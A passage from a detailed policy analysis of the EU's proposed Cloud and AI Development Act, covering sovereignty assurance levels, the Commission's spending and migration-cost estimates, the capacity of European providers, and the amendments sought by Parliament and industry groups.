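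France could be the first country affected. The European Commission treats SecNumCloud, the French certification scheme, as the closest existing equivalent of CADA's framework and bases its estimate of level 2 demand on it. But France relies on EU providers and joint ventures for certified services, whereas level 2 would admit a wholly American-owned provider with enough safeguards. To keep its current protection, France might have to classify the work as public-order work and assign it level 3. Irion's warning is therefore plausible, and the Parliament and the Council could remove much of the doubt by adding a sentence to Article 30 that lets buyers require a higher level.

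### What Warso and Irion would change

Warso and Irion make eight main recommendations:

| Recommendation | What CADA has now |
|---|---|
| Drop public order as the threshold for higher levels, or at least define it broadly | An undefined threshold |
| Allow higher levels for other activities too | Level 1 for all other activities |
| Consult the public before recognising a non-EU country, and publish the assessment of each condition | A Commission decision that member states can block in committee |
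| Ban AI training on a public body's data without its explicit authorisation | From level 2, a ban on training foreign AI systems with data generated by use of the service |
| Check dependence on critical hardware and its supply chains | Checks on software only |
| Give EU-level coordination to an independent board of national authorities | Coordination by the Commission |
| Make the use of several providers the default | An option to consider |
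| Adopt an "open source first" rule | A duty to encourage open source |

The recommendation to require authorisation for AI training would close a gap in the existing ban. Read literally, the ban covers the records a service creates as a ministry uses it, but not necessarily the documents the ministry uploads. Requiring authorisation would protect both kinds of data, including from EU providers, while still letting the ministry share some with a European developer.

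The hardware recommendation needs more care, because no provider could reach level 4 if it required European chips. The Commission found the same problem with the top grade in its own tenders. Level 4 could instead require an inventory of critical hardware and a plan for replacing it. Providers could meet that requirement, and it would at least show buyers how dependent they are on non-European hardware.

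Warso and Irion want an independent board partly because they think the Commission is exposed to geopolitical pressure. The Commission negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so another government could raise a cloud dispute in tariff talks. A board of national authorities would be less exposed to such bargaining, although its members could still face pressure from their own governments.

The open-source provisions may be weaker than they sound. SUSE (2026), a European open-source software company, welcomed the inclusion of "open source first" as a named principle in the articles themselves. But according to the European Commission's summary, Article 41 obliges public bodies to encourage and facilitate the use of open-source over proprietary software. A ministry could probably comply by comparing the options, even if it then renewed its Microsoft licence.

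### How much spending levels 3 and 4 would cover

The European Commission estimates that services at levels 3 and 4 will be worth about €4.5 billion a year by 2030. It starts from a forecast of €320 billion for the EU's public cloud market, meaning cloud services sold to customers of any kind. It assumes that the public sector accounts for 14% of demand and that 10% of the public sector's needs are at levels 3 and 4:

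€320 billion × 14% × 10% = €4.48 billion

With other assumptions about the size of the market and the public sector's share, the result ranges from €2.5 billion to €6.24 billion. Applying the main calculation to each level gives the following picture:

| Level | Share of public-sector uses | Implied spending in 2030 | Can a US-controlled provider compete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | €31.4 billion | Yes |
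| 2 | 20% | €9.0 billion | Yes, if it can prove its safeguards |
| 3 | 9% | €4.0 billion | Not unless the Commission recognises the United States |
| 4 | 1% | €0.4 billion | No |

The 10% figure is the weakest part of the calculation, and the Commission keeps it fixed even in its high and low cases. Some uses cost far more than others, so the share of spending could be well above 10%. Grosswald, citing the Financial Times, puts the top tier at about 1% of the public procurement market, but this is probably the Commission's share of uses presented as a share of spending.

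The percentages also depend heavily on evidence from France. The Commission reports an estimate that 10% of French public-sector uses need more protection than France's SecNumCloud scheme offers, and that the scheme was designed for a fifth to a quarter of the rest. That second group is 18% to 22.5% of all uses, which the Commission rounded to 20% for level 2. The other main source for the percentages is the Commission's discussions with three public authorities.

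Even a large error in the Commission's estimate would make little difference to European providers' market share. By the Commission's figures, levels 3 and 4 would account for 1.4% of the EU cloud market. If European providers had none of that business now and won all of it, their market share would rise from about 15% to between 16% and 17%. If the true share of public spending at these levels were 20%, their market share would rise to about 18%. These comparisons are rough, because the 15% comes from a narrower definition of the market, but they support Warso and Irion's conclusion about the direct effect.

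The hyperscalers might not lose even that much. The companies that the European Commission consulted about sovereign services all said they were counting on new income from large critical systems that are not yet in the cloud, rather than a replacement for existing business. The Commission estimates that 70% of public-sector uses still run on public bodies' own machines, so European providers could grow quickly without taking many contracts from American ones.

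The Commission does expect winning highly sensitive contracts to bring indirect gains, by improving European providers' reputation and helping them sell at lower levels and to private companies. This is plausible, but the Commission gives no figure for it. In the same assessment, it rejected a package of common definitions and guidelines partly because this would "preserve the status quo in market structure". Warso and Irion reach a very similar verdict on the binding rules the Commission chose instead.

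### Whether governments or the Commission could go further

Member states would choose the levels, so the actual figure could exceed the Commission's 10%. If every government used level 3 for the work that the Commission expects at level 2, spending at the top two levels would triple to about €13.4 billion, more than 4% of the whole market.

Governments would have reasons to choose lower levels, though. The European Commission wants them to consider what the market can supply and to avoid level 3 tenders where there is little competition or no suitable service. This is sensible for a hospital that needs working software next year, but it also gives countries more reason to choose a level that American companies can meet the more they depend on American technology. The exemptions for missing services and disproportionate cost would have a similar effect, and some public utilities would be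 outside the purchasing rules altogether, as Eubelius notes.

The Commission could make the system stricter by using its powers to overrule governments and amend the criteria, but it would not have to, and it could also use them to make the system looser. It could, for instance, require stronger proof that a level 2 provider can refuse an American warrant. It probably could not ban foreign control at level 2, because the EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential parts of a law.

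The rules could have a larger effect if they were extended to the private sector. The law firm Freshfields reads CADA as letting the European Commission apply the cloud requirements to private companies in critical sectors, although Article 31 may only let it make risk assessments compulsory. The Commission counts about 25,600 such companies, four times its estimate for comparable public bodies.

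### Demands from European providers and campaigners

Before the Commission published its proposal, European cloud providers called for strict criteria. Underside (2026), a blog on AI, reports that a coalition organised through the trade association CISPE sent the Commission a joint letter in March 2026 asking for safeguards against "sovereignty washing", the marketing of foreign-dependent services as sovereign. The signatories wanted effective control over governance, operational independence, guarantees on where data stay and openness about non-EU dependencies. CADA would only partly meet these demands, because foreign owners could still control providers up to level 2.

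Smaller companies seem keener on sovereignty criteria than large ones. In the European Commission's 2025 consultation, 88% of small and medium-sized companies supported such a criterion in public purchasing, against 31% of large companies. Only 17 smaller companies answered, so the 88% is 15 companies.

A guaranteed market for European suppliers would go further. OVHcloud estimates that it needs 15% of public-sector purchasing to be closed to foreign competition. Based on the European Commission's market forecast, that share would be worth about €6.7 billion in 2030, 50% more than levels 3 and 4. The Commission compared 14 measures for reducing dependence, but none would have reserved a fixed share for European providers.

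Other groups care more about market power and open technology than about the supplier's nationality. In its response to the 2025 consultation, Open Future (2025) asked for public purchasing to favour open and interoperable infrastructure, including community-run projects. The Open Markets Institute warned in *Open Markets Submits Recommendations on Cloud and AI Development Act* that the law would fall short unless it directly confronted the dominance of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

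CADA would not give regulators the power to break up a cloud company or restrict how it treats competitors. The European Commission leaves that to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very powerful digital platforms. In November 2025 the Commission opened two investigations into whether particular cloud providers should be subject to that law's strictest rules, and a third into whether the law can deal with unfair practices in the cloud market. It had not placed any cloud provider under those rules when it proposed CADA. The investigations could therefore affect the hyperscalers' ordinary business more than CADA's assurance levels would.

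### Public bodies as buyers

Andrii Paziuk of the National Aviation University criticises CADA for a gap that would remain even if every provider were European. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Paziuk on Public Authority under the EU Cloud and AI Act* (2026), his paper *Procuring Sovereignty* argues that the proposal treats a public institution mainly as a buyer of qualified services and neglects its need to remain able to carry out its legal duties through them.

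Paziuk distinguishes assurance about the supplier from a public body's control over its own operations. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system on a level 4 cloud to help decide claims. Although the provider is European and nobody abroad can read the data, the office may still be unable to explain why the system recommended rejecting a claim, correct an error, or continue its work if the provider fails.

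Paziuk bases the argument on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 41 protects the right to good administration, including the duty to give reasons for decisions, and Article 47 protects the right to an effective remedy in court. A person cannot easily challenge a decision if the office that made it has no evidence of how it did so. He therefore proposes duties covering the whole life of a digital public service, so that officials remain responsible for giving reasons, preserving evidence, correcting mistakes, intervening, maintaining the service and leaving the provider.

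Other EU laws fill part of this gap. The AI Act, for example, has rules on human oversight for high-risk systems, including those that help decide on welfare benefits. These laws cover continuity and exit less well. From level 2, CADA would require the provider to have a migration plan for its foreign software, but the welfare office might still lack a plan, or the staff, for leaving the provider. Requiring the public body to have a tested exit plan would address Paziuk's concern without changing which companies could bid.

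### The Commission's reply

The European Commission calls its approach "targeted and proportionate" and the measures the least intrusive way to solve the problems it identified. It also points to the EU's trade commitments, which limit how far it can restrict access to public contracts. Non-European providers could still qualify for 90% of public-sector needs, which the Commission presents in its impact assessment as part of a diversified supply. Grosswald thinks politics also played a role, because a broad "Buy European" rule would have invited a confrontation with Washington.

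The trade argument is a good objection to requiring level 3 for ordinary services or setting a fixed European share. Removing the public-order threshold, as Warso and Irion propose, would make the higher levels harder to defend at the WTO.

It is a much weaker answer to their other proposals. Using several providers by default, preferring open-source software, publishing assessments of foreign countries and requiring consent for AI training would not exclude anyone because of nationality, nor would Paziuk's proposed duties for public bodies. The Commission could still object that some of these would be too expensive or complicated for a small town, but it could limit them to larger bodies or more important systems.

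## Whether European suppliers can meet the demand, and at what cost

European providers can already supply most of the basic cloud services that public bodies use. They are much weaker in office software, AI tools and bringing many services together on one platform. The largest cost for public bodies would be moving systems to new providers, which the European Commission estimates at €3 billion to €15 billion. The Commission has not estimated the monetary value of the added security, so whether the move is worth the money depends largely on how much governments value that security.

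### The range of services

The European Commission counts more than 200 services each at Amazon and Microsoft and more than 100 at Google, against about 80 each at the French providers OVHcloud and Scaleway. In the sample the Commission compared, European companies covered core infrastructure and platform services well. The gaps were mainly in AI platforms, integrated data analysis and serverless computing, where the provider runs a customer's code and manages the servers.

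Few customers need a hyperscaler's whole catalogue. The Commission cites Eurostat data showing that EU companies mostly use the cloud for email, office software, file storage, databases and computing power. European suppliers seem able to meet demand for the last three. Office software is among the hardest of these services to buy from a European company, because non-EU companies dominate that field, as the Commission acknowledges in the same assessment.

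A customer who wants a hyperscaler's range of services from European companies has to combine several providers, each with its own tools and procedures. A public body will also find it much harder to hire someone who knows Scaleway's cloud than someone who knows Amazon's, because 1.05 million people hold Amazon certificates, according to the company.

European providers also have far less money to close the gaps. OVHcloud spent €361 million on capital investment in its 2025 financial year, while Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in the third quarter of 2025 alone. Most European providers still depend on their home markets. IONOS earned 56% of its 2024 revenue in Germany, and about 90% of Aruba's customers are in Italy. A ministry in a country without a strong local provider could buy from abroad, but it might find it harder to get support in its own language.

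The Commission expects EU providers to pass level 3's control test easily but to have more difficulty with the security certificate and the software checks. For level 4, it mentions only "emerging" offers for some types of service. The best evidence of what suppliers can do now is the Commission's own sovereign-cloud tender, in which three of the four winning offers reached SEAL-3. But by 2030, the Commission expects yearly demand at levels 3 and 4 to be about 150 times the tender's yearly value.

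A European supplier may also be bought by a non-European company. The Commission describes the planned takeover of Solvinity, a Dutch cloud company, by the American firm Kyndryl. Solvinity runs part of the system that 16.5 million people in the Netherlands use to prove their identity to the tax office and other public services. Under CADA, a provider taken over in this way could lose its level 3 recognition, and customers that had moved to it might have to move again.

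### AI chips and models

Europe is furthest behind in AI hardware. According to the European Commission, companies outside the EU design and make the most advanced AI chips, mainly in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and China. Each additional gigawatt of data-centre capacity needs €3 billion to €4 billion of computing equipment. The Commission estimates that the EU's expansion could require importing €47 billion to €83 billion of chips and servers between 2025 and 2030. A European provider could still use imported hardware to offer AI computing at level 3, but it would have to buy the same chips as the hyperscalers with much less bargaining power.

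The leading AI models are American, and Chinese developers are catching up. The Commission expects this to continue without new measures, and describes European AI companies as "struggling to work at the frontier". Mistral AI, the French developer of large language models, has warned that a shortage of data centres could hold back the development and use of AI in Europe.

This lag would matter little for the assurance levels, since a level 3 service could probably run a foreign model. But in a tender with points for European content, a bidder with a European model might lose more points on quality than it gains for added value. European catalogues also have gaps in AI platforms, so buyers would find fewer European companies offering tools to adapt a model and connect it to their own data.

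### Prices

Sovereign versions of American clouds generally cost more than the ordinary ones. The consulting firm BCG, which the European Commission cites, found list prices 10% to 30% higher. In a January 2026 comparison of six Amazon services, the company's European Sovereign Cloud cost an average of 15% more than its ordinary Frankfurt region.

Evidence on European providers' prices is less consistent. The providers told the Commission that sovereignty requirements should not raise their prices, and that they could even be cheaper than ordinary foreign services. Leitmotiv, a research group, puts European prices at a fifth to a tenth of the market leaders'. That is hard to reconcile with the confidential tenders the Commission saw, where prices for the same level of sovereign service ranged from 12% higher to 10% lower. The tenders are probably the better guide because they reflect what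 buyers would have paid, but the Commission does not disclose how many it saw.

If every service at levels 2 to 4 cost 15% more, public bodies would pay about €2 billion extra in 2030, based on the Commission's market forecast. This excludes the cost of moving, which the Commission estimates separately.

Providers' costs vary widely. One EU company that specialises in sovereign services told the Commission it had invested €1.5 billion, including hardware. Another, which already offers a range of ordinary services, expected to spend €20 million to €40 million adapting them. The second figure suggests that existing European providers could enter this market fairly cheaply, though that company planned to invest gradually and only if demand developed.

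### What the Commission compared

The European Commission assessed six options, three for data centres and three for dependence on foreign providers. It estimated the costs and savings for public authorities over ten years, from 2027 to 2036:

| Option | Main measures | Costs | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres A | Guidelines and a forum | €1–2 million | €0.1–0.6 million |
| Data centres B | Faster permits, run by member states | €106–236 million | €166–277 million |
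| Data centres C | Faster permits and funding, run by the EU | €84–90 million | €6–19 million |
| Dependence A | Common criteria and guidelines | €14–15 million | Too small to estimate |
| Dependence B | Voluntary risk assessments and award criteria; shared capacity | €0.8–4.4 billion | €8–17 billion |
| Dependence C | Binding risk assessments and award criteria; joint buying; open source | €4–18 billion | €21–61 billion |

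The Commission chose option B for data centres and option C to address dependence, and added EU funding for research and strategic data-centre projects. Agence Europe compares the moving costs under the voluntary option with the savings under the binding one, which makes the balance of costs and savings look better than it is.

The binding option would cost cloud providers €233 million to €484 million, mostly for changes to their services and audits. The Commission assumes that 600 services would go through an audit by 2036, four times as many as under the voluntary option. It expects providers to save €2 billion to €5.1 billion, mainly because one audit would be valid throughout the EU. Private companies in critical sectors could spend another €486 million to €2.6 billion adding foreign control to their risk assessments. CADA would leave those assessments voluntary at first, so the actual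 cost could be much lower.

The savings for public bodies come mostly from joint purchasing, sharing spare capacity and using more open-source software, none of which depends on the assurance levels. The levels do cause the moving costs, which account for most of the €4 billion to €18 billion. In its table of administrative costs, the Commission credits the sovereignty scheme with saving public bodies only about €2.5 million in tenders over the ten years. The EU could therefore pursue most of the savings without the levels. The levels are worth their cost only if they improve security and continuity enough, and the Commission describes those benefits but does not estimate their value in money.

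The savings estimate also relies on optimistic assumptions about joint purchasing. It assumes that the Commission would handle 2% of national cloud and AI purchases at first and 20% by the end, with discounts rising from 10% to between 20% and 40%. At the public spending forecast for 2030, joint purchasing would save €1.8 billion to €3.6 billion in the final year alone. But governments would not have to take part, and a hospital with unusual software might gain little from a standard contract.

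#### A market share of 30%

According to Agence Europe, the Commission wants European providers to hold 30% of the European market by 2035, double their present share. Agence Europe contrasts this target with the 17% share in the Commission's "optimistic" scenario, although that scenario probably assumes there is no Act.

Public purchasing alone could not achieve the 30% target. Public contracts make up about 14% of EU demand. If European providers won all of them and kept 15% of the private market, they would have about 27% of the total. Reaching 30% would require many private companies to switch supplier, which CADA does not oblige them to do.

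The wider economic case also depends on private companies. The European Commission cites a McKinsey estimate that AI could add €480 billion a year to Europe's economy by 2030 if companies adopt it widely and European providers capture most of the value. If companies adopt it just as widely but still depend on foreign providers, the estimate is €375 billion. If adoption is slow, it is €80 billion to €100 billion. By these estimates, how quickly Europe adopts AI matters far more than who supplies it, so rules that delayed adoption could easily cost more than they gained.

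### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's objections

The Commission received a positive opinion from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board on 8 May 2026, after two negative ones. The Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contains all three opinions.

After its January meeting, the Board found that the Commission had not clearly defined its "sovereign" solutions or fully counted the costs of adjusting to them. It called the benefit-to-cost ratios "not plausible". The Commission submitted a new version in February, but the Board again concluded that the estimated benefits appeared too high, and that the results seemed to be driven by assumptions the Commission itself acknowledged were arbitrary. It also wanted to know which sovereign services EU providers did not yet offer, and how much time and money they would need to develop equivalents.

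A second negative opinion is normally final, but the responsible department can ask for political guidance on whether to continue. The Commission submitted a third version on 30 April. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board approved it eight days later and asked for several improvements:

- a better discussion of whether the estimated split of public-sector uses between the four levels is representative;
- the costs of moving systems in a summary table of costs and benefits;
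- more detail on the unfinished EUCS certification scheme and what happens if it is late;
- an analysis of the expertise that public bodies would need for open source and joint purchasing;
- a clearer explanation of the award criteria.

The Commission responded to some of this. The published assessment explains how it arrived at the split, although the evidence is still thin, and discusses the costs of moving at length. But its main comparison table puts public bodies' costs under the binding option at €100 million to €5 billion, while the text puts them at €4 billion to €18 billion. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) contains no totals, only the conclusion that benefits would outweigh costs.

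The award criteria have also changed since the Board reviewed them. The earlier version rewarded technology from "outside of the country of dependencies", and the Board asked why the Commission had not chosen "within the EU". The proposal now mainly rewards European content. Under the earlier wording, a Japanese server could presumably have scored as well as a German one, so the criteria would have been easier to defend under trade law against a complaint from Japan.

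### Moving within 12 months

The European Commission says that none of its measures requires a public body to move an existing service to another provider. This conflicts with Article 29, which would give a body at most 12 months to move once a risk assessment required it. The Commission's estimates seem to assume that public bodies would move gradually, as their contracts expire.

It gives two examples of moving a single application to a sovereign platform:

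- A busy web application that costs €2 million a year to run, with a large database and several search systems, would need two full-time staff for six months.
- A public document service with 1.5 billion records and more than 100 million visits a year would need about 8,000 hours of work, or 4.5 full-time staff for a year. Part of that effort goes into replacing proprietary software with open-source alternatives.

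Neither application handles personal data, and neither would endanger anyone if it failed for an hour. A hospital's records system would need more testing, and staff would have to keep the old system running during the move. If moving the document service takes a year, 12 months allows no extra time for a harder move.

The limit is even tighter for an organisation with many systems to move. The Commission estimates the work for one application at 50 days if it is small, 400 if it is medium-sized and 1,000 if it is large. It then applies these figures to three typical authorities:

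| Authority | IT systems | Systems to move | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized municipality | 200 | 60 | €4.7–6.0 million |
| National agency | 800 | 72 | €7.3–8.6 million |
| Large ministry | 1,500 | Not specified | €16.6–18.6 million |

The agency's 72 systems would take about 15,000 working days, which would occupy a team of 14 for five years. To finish in 12 months, the agency would need about 68 people while thousands of other public bodies were looking for the same specialists.

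These examples also suggest that the overall estimate is low. Divided among the 6,400 public bodies in the Commission's calculation, €3 billion to €15 billion is €0.5 million to €2.3 million each, well below even the municipality's cost. This is mainly because the total includes only some critical applications moving to levels 3 and 4, and leaves out moves to levels 1 and 2. If all 6,400 bodies had the municipality's costs, the total would be at least €30 billion, although some of them would have changed provider anyway when their contracts ended.

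In October 2025, the government of Schleswig-Holstein, a state in northern Germany, announced that it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email software to open-source programs in six months. Staff complained of delays and failures during the switch. Replacing Microsoft Office with the open-source LibreOffice took longer, because some specialised government programs worked only with Microsoft Office. The state government had approved that change in April 2024, and many offices were still using Microsoft's programs more than a year later. The state was changing software, not cloud providers, but its experience suggests that a single service can move within a year while everything connected to it may take longer.

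Other governments have started with smaller steps. France is replacing American videoconferencing tools with its own open-source service, Visio, which few other systems depend on. Finland postponed moving its election system to Amazon's cloud, which avoided a later migration off it.

Without a fixed 12-month limit, public bodies might postpone the work indefinitely, as France did with its health data platform. But a deadline that many cannot meet would push them to use CADA's exemptions or to move so hastily that they endanger the services the law is meant to protect. Separate deadlines for each system, starting with the most critical, would keep pressure on agencies without requiring them to move everything at once.

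### Sharing, joint buying and open source

Under Articles 34 to 36 of CADA, public bodies could share data-centre and cloud capacity that they own and control. For example, a Finnish agency with idle servers could offer them to an Estonian one through a platform run by the European Commission, which estimates the cost at €170 million to €260 million. Sharing would reduce dependence on foreign companies, but it would not necessarily help European ones, since a public body that borrows capacity doesn't need to buy it.

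Articles 37 to 40 would let the Commission buy cloud and AI services on behalf of public bodies that choose to join. This is meant to give European providers large, stable contracts like those that helped American companies grow. But the participants would decide what to buy, and the Commission's description does not reserve the contracts for European bidders, so at levels 1 and 2 a hyperscaler could win them by offering the biggest discount.

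Articles 41 to 44 would encourage public bodies to use open-source software and to share the software they develop, with the help of specialised offices. A town could then adapt a permit system that another town had already paid for. The Commission expects lower licence costs but warns that volunteers or very small teams maintain many widely used components. For example, Log4j, a logging tool maintained mostly by one person, had a flaw that exposed systems around the world in 2021. Sharing software would make public bodies less dependent on a single vendor only if they spent some of the money they saved on maintaining the code.

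### Faster permits for data centres

The data-centre measures in Articles 10 to 14 are the most direct attempt to increase supply. In its proposal, the European Commission aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Member states would identify areas suitable for fast construction and appoint someone to guide developers through the paperwork. The Commission estimates that this would shorten the average project from 32 months to 18 and bring developers €8 billion to €27 billion in benefits over ten years.

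Foreign companies could also use the fast-track areas, and would probably benefit most. The Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. They often reserve space before a building is finished, leaving European providers the remaining space on worse terms. Extra capacity should still help smaller companies by easing prices, which have risen 51% since 2022 for small leases. It would help them more if governments reserved part of each area for companies that cannot commit to a whole building in advance.

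Electricity could limit suppliers' ability to meet demand. Connecting a data centre to the grid takes three to five years in newer markets such as Italy and Spain, and seven to ten in established centres such as Frankfurt and Dublin. The Commission left grid capacity to separate energy legislation, so faster permits would achieve little where developers still have to wait years for power. Industrial electricity also costs about twice as much in the EU as in the United States, and energy accounts for 40% to 50% of a data centre's running costs. European and American companies pay the same high prices for a data centre in Frankfurt, but a hyperscaler can spread them across a worldwide business.

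## What the Parliament and national governments want changed

In November 2026, the European Parliament's two co-rapporteurs, the members leading its work on CADA, presented a draft report. Their amendments would tighten the rules on foreign control and extend some of them to private companies. National governments have also begun amending the text in the Council but have not published their changes.

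### Where the proposal stands

Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) covered the draft report on 11 November. CADA has two co-rapporteurs because the Parliament is using a joint procedure, in which committees share a file and vote on it together. Other members can propose amendments before the vote. Unless the full Parliament objects to the result, the co-rapporteurs can then negotiate with the Council.

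The draft would change the text extensively. By Amendment 80, it has reached only Article 5 of CADA's 48 articles. In *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*, Cattan (2026) quotes the co-rapporteurs as seeking a balance "between a robust sovereignty framework and openness towards the market". Cattan supports the draft and urges the rest of the Parliament to defend it against the Council.

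Ireland chairs the Council's meetings until the end of 2026 and has produced two sets of amendments to parts of CADA. Lithuania takes over in January 2027 and Greece in July. The institutions aim to reach a deal by the end of that year, so one of those two countries would have to conclude the talks to meet the target. No single government could block CADA, because the Council can approve it with the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

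Two advisory bodies have also been working on opinions, which the Parliament and the Council would not have to follow. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other groups, was drafting one on the European Commission's proposal in August. René Jansen, a Dutch member of the European Committee of the Regions, is preparing the other, according to that committee's *Stakeholder consultation on Cloud and AI Development Act*. His opinion could be useful on practical matters, since many of the towns and regions the committee represents would have to follow the purchasing rules.

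### What governments and political groups have said

The clearest joint statement from governments is still the Council's conclusions of December 2025, which called for common criteria for sovereign cloud services. The Council adopts conclusions by consensus, so all 27 governments accepted the general aim. But they did so six months before seeing the Commission's text, and the conclusions do not commit any of them to the proposal's four levels or its ban on foreign control.

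The Dutch government has seen the text and supports it in broad outline, but that does not rule out amendments.

National practice is weaker evidence of what a government wants from CADA. France has strict rules for sensitive state data but could still prefer to make such decisions itself. The French senators who called for a European preference were speaking for their inquiry, not for the government. Propp reports a general shift among northern governments, but that does not show how any of them would vote on a particular article.

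The aim has support on both the left and the right in the Parliament. On 22 January 2026, the Parliament adopted a resolution on technological sovereignty. Its rapporteur was Sarah Knafo, a French member of the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026) describes the resolution as a strong call to strengthen European technological sovereignty. The resolution is not binding and came before CADA.

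The centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the Parliament's second-largest group, made a more specific demand on the eve of the proposal, calling for "European ownership criteria". The group also wanted "trusted European platforms under democratic public governance", citing growing uncertainty in digital cooperation with the United States (Agence Europe, *S&D group in European Parliament wants “European ownership criteria”*).

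### The main changes under discussion

Industry associations are asking lawmakers for amendments too. In *Cloud AI Development Act*, Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, welcomes the proposal but wants changes to the sovereignty framework. Connect Europe (2026), which represents large European telecoms companies, calls CADA "timely and essential". CCIA Europe, by contrast, asked lawmakers in June to abandon the text.

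| Provision | As proposed | Change sought | Who wants it | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level criteria and audits | Four levels, with private auditors from level 2 | Fewer loopholes and stronger audits; verifiable criteria | Co-rapporteurs; Bitkom | Drafting |
| Choice of level | Member states decide, and the Commission can overrule them | More consistent risk assessments | Co-rapporteurs | Mostly drafting |
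| Ownership | No foreign control at levels 3 and 4, with one exception at level 3 | "European ownership criteria" | S&D group | Aim |
| Non-EU countries | Six conditions for recognition at level 3 | Openness to "trusted partners" | Bitkom | Depends on the meaning of "trusted" |
| Private companies | Voluntary risk assessments at first | Binding requirements for critical operators | Co-rapporteurs | Aim |
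| European content | Extra points in innovative cloud and AI tenders | "Real market opportunities" for European providers | Connect Europe | Aim |
| Open source | A duty to encourage its use | A duty to justify closed software | Co-rapporteurs | Aim |

### Level criteria and audits

According to Cattan, the draft report would close "various loopholes" in the sovereignty framework and strengthen audits without putting European companies at a disadvantage. These aims can conflict, because stricter audits make it harder for a provider to hide a foreign owner's influence but are hardest for small companies to afford. Checking the auditors properly would avoid much of this problem. For example, a provider could be required to disclose earlier negative audit opinions, which would cost it almost nothing.

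Bitkom wants the criteria to be objective, transparent and verifiable. The Commission would presumably agree, so the dispute is over how to draft them. The "unable to comply" test is the best place to start because it determines whether American-owned providers can reach level 2, which the Commission expects to cover twice as many uses as levels 3 and 4 together.

### Who decides which level an activity needs

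Cattan reports that the co-rapporteurs want more harmonisation and more consistent risk assessments. American companies are also concerned about differences between countries, but they want fewer barriers, while the co-rapporteurs want firmer rules.

Making the Commission's assessment method binding would move less power from governments to the EU than a single EU list of activities and levels, because each state would still apply the method to its own hospitals and tax offices. A single list would be more predictable for providers, but it would take most of the decision away from governments. A binding method seems the better compromise, especially if states had to publish a summary of their results that did not identify individual systems.

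Bitkom adds that the levels should be risk-based and reflect how sensitive each use case is. This would favour the narrow reading of Article 30, under which the level depends on each activity rather than the whole authority. Lawmakers could make that reading explicit by replacing "authorities whose activities have been identified" with a reference to the activities themselves.

### The ownership rule

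The S&D group's demand for "European ownership criteria" could go further than CADA's control test. Suppose thousands of American investors together hold 60% of a French cloud company, but none has decisive influence. The company would pass the control test at level 3 but fail an ownership test that required EU shareholders to hold a majority.

An ownership test could also be too lenient if it replaced the control test. An American company with 30% of the shares and a veto over strategic decisions might control a provider even though European shareholders owned most of it. Control is therefore the better measure for protection against foreign orders, while ownership matters more if the aim is to keep profits and investment in Europe.

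The group linked its demand to building cloud and AI capacity, so it may have meant public funding as much as public purchasing. Applying ownership criteria to levels 1 and 2 would be a much larger change, because it could exclude American-controlled providers from the 90% of public-sector uses for which they can still compete or try to qualify.

### The exception for non-EU countries

Bitkom wants openness to "trusted partners" without "diluting the framework". If a trusted partner is a country that meets the six conditions in Article 18, lawmakers could meet this request mainly by changing the drafting. They could give countries a way to apply, set a deadline for the Commission's answer and explain how to judge sanctions laws that could, in theory, interrupt a service. British and Japanese companies would then have a more realistic route to level 3.

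If "trusted" instead means a political or military ally, the change could undermine the purpose of the rules. The United States could qualify because it is a NATO member, even though its laws on data access, sanctions and export controls are the main reason the rules were proposed.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre defines digital sovereignty as strategic independence "while remaining open and connected to global networks". That definition includes openness in the aim but does not settle how much legal risk the EU should accept from an ally. Publishing the assessment of each country, as Warso and Irion propose, would help by showing whether the Commission had recognised a country for its laws or for diplomatic reasons.

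### Private companies

The largest change in the draft report is probably extending mandatory sovereignty requirements to private critical operators. The Commission's text would leave even risk assessments voluntary for these companies at first.

Cattan argues that exempting the private sector makes little sense, given its growing role in society and the risks its activities can carry. Patients at public and private hospitals, for example, face the same danger. Extending the rules to the private sector would also change the market far more, since public bodies account for only about 14% of EU cloud demand.

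However, moving critical applications could cost the roughly 25,600 private companies in critical sectors a total of €12 billion to €60 billion, if each spent as much as the Commission expects a public body to spend. This is only a rough estimate, because a small clinic and an international bank have very different systems.

Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that the telecoms association likes the general direction of the draft report but is wary of this extension. Members such as Deutsche Telekom and Orange sell cloud services and could win customers from American competitors. But they also run networks in a sector that NIS2 lists as critical, so they might have to replace American services they use. Their caution is good evidence that the extension would be costly, because they are among the companies most likely to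 gain from it.

Requiring a private hospital to keep a tested plan for losing its cloud provider would improve continuity without dictating whom it buys from. A requirement to use a level 3 service would exclude American-controlled providers and could lead to a dispute under the GATS, the WTO's agreement on services. A continuity duty for all critical operators, with assurance levels required only for the most dangerous dependencies, would be easier to defend.

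Putting any binding duty in the regulation itself, instead of leaving it to a later delegated act, would at least make the Parliament and the Council responsible for it.

### European content and open source

Connect Europe wants CADA to use public demand to create "real market opportunities" for European providers, and wants sovereignty requirements to be "ambitious but proportionate". The points for European content serve the first aim, but Article 32 limits them to innovative cloud services and AI systems. Removing the word "innovative" would extend them to ordinary storage and office software, which public bodies regularly buy. For many providers, that could matter more than raising the Commission's suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120.

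Such an amendment would be short, but lawmakers disagree about what CADA is for. Those who see it mainly as a security law have little reason to favour European servers in every tender, while those who want to build up European industry have good reason to, although this would worsen the conflict with the EU's procurement commitments.

The co-rapporteurs also want public authorities to justify choosing closed software over open-source alternatives. This is stricter than the proposed duty to encourage open source. But its effect would depend on whether someone checked the reasons, and CADA has few ways to enforce rules against buyers. The draft would also have the Commission help maintain essential open-source software.

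### Data centres

Connect Europe's most detailed requests concern data centres. It supports faster permits but fears that limiting them to special zones would create a "two-speed" system and mainly benefit the largest companies, which can mobilise money and staff more quickly. It therefore wants to:

- apply simpler permits and predictable deadlines to projects anywhere in the EU;
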